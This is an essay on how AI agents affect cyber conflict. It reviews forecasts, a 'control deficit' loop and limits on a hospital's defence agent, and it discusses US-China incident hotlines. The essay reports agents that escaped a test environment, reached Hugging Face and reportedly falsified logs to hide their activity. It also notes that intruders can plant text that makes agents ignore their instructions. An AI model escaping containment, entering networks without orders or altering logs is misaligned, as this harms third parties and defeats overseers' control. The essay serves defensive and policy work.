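No experiments test this directly, so forecasters reason from how AI is likely to affect attackers and defenders. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to tame cyber conflict between states. He argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI models are much better at detection than deception. Automation lets attackers work faster, but the hardest operations need original and cunning methods, and automation makes those operations more likely to fail. Large organisations have the most data to train their defences on, so the defender's advantage should be greatest where states attack well-protected targets.

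Maschmeyer supports this with the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude in 2025. It succeeded against only a few of its roughly 30 targets and relied mostly on known tools that a good defender can detect. He also discusses a breach of the Mexican government in which hackers needed more than 1,000 prompts to AI models to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data. A month earlier, a group working without AI had taken more than 15 times as much.

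He published the essay in April 2026. Three months later, OpenAI's agents showed skill at Hugging Face that is hard to reconcile with his view that language models have built-in limits as attackers. His claim about detection held up better, since an AI system noticed that intrusion, though containing it took more than one attempt.

Michael Sulmeyer expects almost the opposite of what Maschmeyer does. In his 2026 RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, he argues that cyber operations have not had broad and lasting effects because attackers could not confidently predict what an operation would do, had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts. He thinks AI agents will mainly remove the shortage of experts and so give cyber operations much more strategic potential.

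Greater potential does not by itself mean more conflict. But if attackers gain experts faster than they gain the ability to predict effects, they will carry out more operations that could go wrong. Suppose each operation has a 1% chance of spreading to a system that the attacker meant to leave alone. With 20 operations a year, the chance of at least one such accident is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With 200 operations, it is about 87%, even though each one is as safe as before.

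A March 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers future systems it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. These would carry out whole campaigns that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. A summary in Just Security by members of the report's team says such agents could be feasible before the end of the decade. It expects states to still want to avoid serious escalation. Its greater concern is that an operation could spread too far, or look like an attack on the systems controlling nuclear weapons, and cause a crisis before anyone can explain what happened. The summary describes this as unlikely but potentially disastrous.

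Maschmeyer and the autonomous-agent report both see a risk of accidental escalation, though their forecasts differ. Maschmeyer predicts a calmer future, with one exception. If attacks become harder, a state may gamble on a single dramatic strike, which carries a higher risk of escalating a conflict by mistake. The autonomous-agent report describes a similar danger, but because it expects attacks to become easier and more frequent. Governments should therefore prepare for accidents whichever forecast is right.

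Maschmeyer's prediction is also limited to cyber conflict. He expects states to use cyber operations less as those operations become less useful relative to physical force. But if strong defences stop states from using cyber operations to relieve pressure in a crisis, there could be less cyber conflict and more bombing.

He says his forecast also depends on attackers and defenders both adopting AI, organisations repairing flaws as quickly as AI finds them, and the technology not changing fundamentally. A regional hospital is unlikely to repair flaws that quickly any time soon. He accepts that smaller organisations will suffer more attacks, and some of those will look like the work of a foreign state.

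### The control deficit

Even if officials know that an AI agent is not ready, they may deploy it because a rival has one. Dotterrer and colleagues call the gap between what cyber agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly the "control deficit", and they argue that it sustains itself in a loop:

1. Agents are unreliable, hard to interpret and open to manipulation, so operators do not trust them.
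2. Organisations that do not trust agents delay using them, and policymakers then have little experience on which to base good rules.
3. Without good rules, advances in the technology reach attackers as easily as defenders.
4. As attackers adopt agents, defenders come under pressure to deploy their own before anyone has solved the original problems.

Because of this loop, fixing one problem at a time may not be enough. For example, better explanations might increase operators' trust, but they would not help much if the agents were still easy to manipulate.

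Dotterrer and colleagues call the last step of the loop "escalation risks", by which they mostly mean the spread of offensive capability to people who previously lacked the skill. This spread could escalate conflict between states, but they do not trace how. They also have not measured how strong any link in the loop is, because their method was a structured discussion among experts, with weekly meetings over three months.

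Distrust of AI keeps people in charge, while competition pushes organisations to hand over more decisions to it. If distrust is stronger, a military unit may respond slowly but is unlikely to start a conflict by accident. A unit driven more by competition may deploy an agent that its operators cannot supervise, and its rival may do the same for the same reason. This resembles the cybersecurity dilemma because each side's haste makes the other feel less safe.

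A mixed team can also misjudge who attacked it when more groups gain the ability to carry out an attack. Suppose ten equally active groups can carry out a type of intrusion, and eight of them work for states. An analyst who sees such an intrusion can reasonably put the probability of a state attack at 80%. If AI gives the same ability to 90 equally active criminal groups, the probability falls to 8%. An AI system trained on older incident reports would still associate the method with states, and so would an experienced analyst. The analyst might then take the system's matching output as confirmation, although both judgments would be based on the same outdated pattern.

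## What can stop an automated incident from becoming a conflict?

The exchange between the two invented electricity companies began with a criminal guessing passwords and ended with each government reading a report of a foreign attack. A few simple rules, which each company could have adopted by itself, would have prevented most of it. North's system could have blocked South's server without scanning it, and South's could have left the shared data link alone. Other safeguards need help from whoever lost control of an agent, or an agreement between governments.

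### Who may do what at the hospital

Before an incident, the hospital can decide who may take each kind of action. The delays in this invented example are rough guesses for a small night shift.

| Action | Who decides | What the agent may do | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs, rota and leave calendar | Agent | Act alone | None |
| Disable an ordinary account or isolate a laptop | Agent, under supervision with veto | Act alone, up to 20 times an hour | None |
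| Block traffic from a partner organisation | Night analyst | Block it for 15 minutes while the analyst telephones the partner | None at first |
| Isolate the imaging server | Night analyst and senior doctor on duty | Propose it | 10 minutes |
| Wipe a machine in the hospital | Security chief | Propose it and copy the evidence | Hours |
| Send evidence to the police, or ask a hosting company to switch off a machine | Security chief or a named deputy | Draft the message | 1 hour |
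| Publicly blame a group or state | Chief executive, after two separate attributions | Collect evidence | Days or weeks |
| Scan or enter a foreign machine | Nobody at the hospital | Nothing | The police or government decide |

The rules for laptops and the imaging server follow from the earlier containment thresholds. The remaining rules depend more on who else an action affects and whether the hospital can undo it.

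On the night of the radiographer's login, the agent disables her account at 2:51. It then finds that somebody has copied patient files to a machine abroad, and drafts a request to the company that hosts the machine. The security chief sends the request at about 3:50. The thief may have moved the files during that hour. But breaking into the machine at 2:52 to delete them would help only if the thief had made no other copy, which the hospital can't know.

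### Limits the agent cannot lift

The hospital should build the limits in this table into its network rather than rely on written instructions, because an intruder can plant text that leads the agent to ignore those instructions. The agent's account should have no rights on the imaging server, and a firewall should drop any connection the agent tries to open to an outside machine, except those to a short list of lookup services.

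Such limits would keep an agent out of a third country's university server and stop two automated defenders from attacking each other, without slowing containment. Dotterrer and colleagues give some indirect support for setting the boundary at the edge of the network. They report that defence agents trained by trial and error are good at quick tactical choices, such as adjusting firewall rules, but struggle with unfamiliar networks and with tasks that depend on context. An attacker's network is unfamiliar, and whether to enter it depends almost entirely on context.

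Technical limits can fail too. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face after getting out of a test environment. Those agents were looking for flaws to exploit, which made them harder to confine than an agent that reads logs. The hospital would still want an alarm whenever its agent tries a forbidden connection.

Official advice supports such limits. In December 2025, American, Australian and other allied agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in industrial systems such as power stations. They advise operators to send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to the control network, and say that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. If South had followed this advice, its AI could have reported the suspicious traffic but might have had no way to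 cut the data link. In their 2026 joint guidance on AI agents, the agencies advise starting with low-risk tasks and not giving agents broad access.

The US standards institute NIST published a draft Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, so a SOC can use it as a checklist when it introduces an agent. All this guidance deals mainly with an operator's own losses, so an operator could follow it carefully and still alarm a neighbouring state.

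### Reversible actions and automatic pauses

Letting machines act alone only when people can undo the action limits the damage from a mistake, but undoing the action may not change what the other side has already concluded. South could have restored North's traffic in seconds, but by then North's system had counted the lost link as evidence of an attack. The hospital's table therefore has different rules for a partner's traffic and for a laptop. The agent's block on a partner ends after 15 minutes unless the analyst renews it, and she has to call the partner in the meantime. If she is too busy to renew the block, a real intruder could use the reopened link.

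The limit of 20 accounts or laptops an hour gives people time to notice a faulty rule before it isolates a thousand laptops. But an intrusion could spread faster than the limit allows for, and the analyst would then have to approve more actions.

Financial markets provide evidence that even a very short pause can help. On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in the price of a widely traded US share-index future. The exchange's software stopped trading in the future for five seconds, after which the price steadied and then recovered, according to a joint report by two US market regulators. However, the exchange could stop every trader at once because it handled all the orders. Nobody has that control over two countries' networks, so each defender has to pause by itself, when it may believe it is under attack.

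### A named person for anything outside

Under the hospital's table, only the security chief or a named deputy can send a request that affects someone else's machine. This makes it harder for each person in a chain to assume that another has checked the evidence. It also gives outsiders someone to call. If North's analysts had known whom to call at South, they might have learned about the criminal before the two governments became involved.

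The delay is about an hour at night, which is usually acceptable once the intrusion is contained. No experiment described here has tested whether having a named decision-maker prevents mistaken action abroad. A security chief who receives two requests a month can at least question each one, but with 50 a night would probably approve them as quickly as the hospital's analyst did.

### A second opinion on who attacked

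Two people who agree about an attacker may have made the same mistake. Suppose an analyst wrongly blames a state for 10% of the intrusions that criminals carry out. If a second analyst makes the same mistake equally often but independently, both will blame a state in only 1% of these cases:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Now suppose the second analyst reads the first one's conclusion and copies it 80% of the time, judging independently only in the other 20%. Both will then be wrong in

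0.10 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 8%

of the cases, so the second opinion has removed less than a fifth of the mistakes. Using a second AI model would not solve this if both models had learned from the same old incident reports. The second team should start from the raw evidence, preferably with a source that the first team lacked, and should be free to conclude that the intrusion was an accident. The matching credentials in one account of the Hugging Face case were evidence of this independent kind.

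Requiring two analysts to agree also means missing more real state attacks. If each independently recognises 80% of them, both will recognise only 64%. Reaching agreement may take days, which is too long for deciding whether to isolate a laptop but seldom too long for deciding whether to accuse a government.

### Records that outsiders can trust

When an agent breaks into a foreign network without orders, its owner may have to convince that country's government that nobody ordered the intrusion. A record useful for this would include the agent's instructions, its model version, everything it read and did, and the name of anyone who approved an action. The agent also needs its own account, so that its commands are not logged under an analyst's name.

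The agent must also be unable to rewrite the record. Reuters reported that the agents at Hugging Face had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. One protection is to link the entries. A hash function H turns any text into a short code that changes if the text changes. Each entry eᵢ gets a code calculated from the entry itself and the code before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If each log entry has a code computed from that entry and the previous code, changing an old entry would change every later code. A hospital could send its latest code to an outside body every hour, so that anyone with the log could later check whether earlier entries had been altered. This takes almost no time during an incident. However, the check can't show that the log was complete to begin with, and a military unit may refuse to show its logs to a rival because they would reveal how the unit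 works.

Drills can reveal weaknesses that are easy to fix. The hospital could spend an hour each quarter responding to a false report that its agent had attacked a foreign clinic, to test whether the night analyst can stop the agent, find its log and reach someone at the clinic. OpenAI's notice to Australia sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, a problem that a practice email might have exposed. Drills can measure how long such steps take, but they are less useful for predicting how officials would behave if they thought the attack was real.

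### Early notice and help for defenders

When an organisation's agent has entered somebody else's system, the organisation often knows that no hostile state was involved, but the victim does not. The late notices of 2026 left victims without this information for days or weeks. A useful first message could be a short list of when the agent was active, which addresses it used, what it may have accessed or changed, and whom to call. The sender can correct the details later.

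An operator's notice that its AI agent caused an intrusion prevents retaliation against the wrong party only if the victim believes it. An attacker could send a false notice to make a deliberate intrusion look like an accident, so the victim should ask for details that only the operator would have, such as the exact commands the agent ran, and compare them with its own logs. Companies may also delay giving notice because it means admitting fault and could lead to a lawsuit. A legal duty to report would make them less tempted to delay, but it can't help until the operator realizes that its agent is missing.

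Defenders can shorten the period of uncertainty if they have a capable model to read the evidence. Dotterrer and colleagues note that one person can deploy automated attacks with little infrastructure, while automated defence takes a lot of integration, testing and coordination. Safety filters add to defenders' disadvantage when they block a defender's request, as happened to Hugging Face.

Vetting customers in advance can reduce these refusals without helping many attackers. In the earlier example, a model provider needed the chance of dealing with an attacker to be below about 1%, but 5% of the people asking were attackers. Suppose a vetting programme admits 95% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers. The share of attackers among its members is then

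(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

and the provider can answer. If the programme admitted 20% of the attackers, the share would be 1.1%, and the provider should still refuse. Vetting therefore has to be fairly strict, which takes time and may exclude small or foreign organisations. Access across borders is also a political question. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists China's access to American models among the issues that talks between the two governments need to address.

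### What did Washington and Beijing agree?

Governments need a direct way to notify each other, since one may not believe a message from a company in a rival country. Talks between the United States and China on AI safety were among the main results of the two presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Before the presidents' next summit, in Washington that September, negotiators proposed that each government tell the other when an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the proposal also covered warnings about rogue AI systems anywhere in the world.

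The presidents agreed to something less specific. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's statement the next day used the term AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are otherwise almost identical. The countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A runaway military agent could presumably fall under either arrangement.

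Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Medicare would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's. The same is true of an agent that entered a military network and broke nothing, although that might frighten a government more than a brief hospital outage.

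The proposal made before the summit addresses the risk of escalation better, because it covers harmless actions that look hostile. But it requires the sender to guess how the other side will interpret those actions. If the threshold for sending a warning is too low, urgent warnings may also get lost among minor ones. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by early October.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government could use the channel to admit an accident. After a deliberate attack by an unknown party, it would more likely ask whether the other side was responsible and would have to decide how far to trust the answer.

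By mid-November, public statements had also not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions, while Sisson thought that anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The governments need to settle this because they may otherwise choose people with different expertise, as they did for a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation consisted of technical experts, but China sent political and foreign policy officials, as Brookings notes. A diplomat who receives an agent's log from a technical expert may not be able to judge it.

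### What the November talks produced

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

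Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and that the state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as wanting AI to remain "under human control". When NBC asked Trump what minimal safeguards he and Xi had in mind, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

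By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working. According to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), Trump and Xi were expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give the two governments another chance to settle the details.

The understanding on military decisions could prevent a machine from starting a large attack by itself. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not said which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how either side would check compliance. Scanning a server or deleting a few files would probably not count as major, and the invented exchange between North and South began with smaller acts than that. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there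 are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or worsen a war. The two governments could usefully work through some in their dialogue, since each would have to say what it would find alarming.

### Is the channel too thin to matter?

Sceptics expect little from the dialogue. According to the Asia Society analysis, leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up. Distrust is another obstacle. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times saw Trump's approach as a tactic before the American midterm elections, and thought Washington wanted to use the talks to impose AI rules that served its own interests. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he thought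 dialogue could still build some confidence.

Even a well-designed channel needs somebody willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. *Call me maybe*, an investigation written for philanthropic donors about crisis hotlines, found clear reasoning behind the hotlines but little empirical evidence that they work. Better evidence will be hard to get because nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline and compare the outcomes.

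The most famous crisis line between governments began with basic technology. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph company's messenger to collect its urgent cables, according to an article in Lawfare. The American and Soviet governments agreed on a direct line the following year. It was a teleprinter link that carried only text, and they did not agree to add satellite connections until 1971.

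That simple link was enough for the kind of message an AI channel would need to carry. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States sent aircraft towards the American ship Liberty after it was attacked in the eastern Mediterranean. Washington used the line to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for part of an attack. Nobody can know what Moscow would have done without the message, but it took little effort to send, and such a mistake could have been very dangerous.

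The comparison is imperfect because President Johnson knew where he had sent the aircraft. In June 2026 the American government could not have warned Australia about the agent in the Medicare portal, because OpenAI had not yet noticed it. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Without such rules, a government might use the new channel to deny an intrusion in good faith and have to correct itself a week later.
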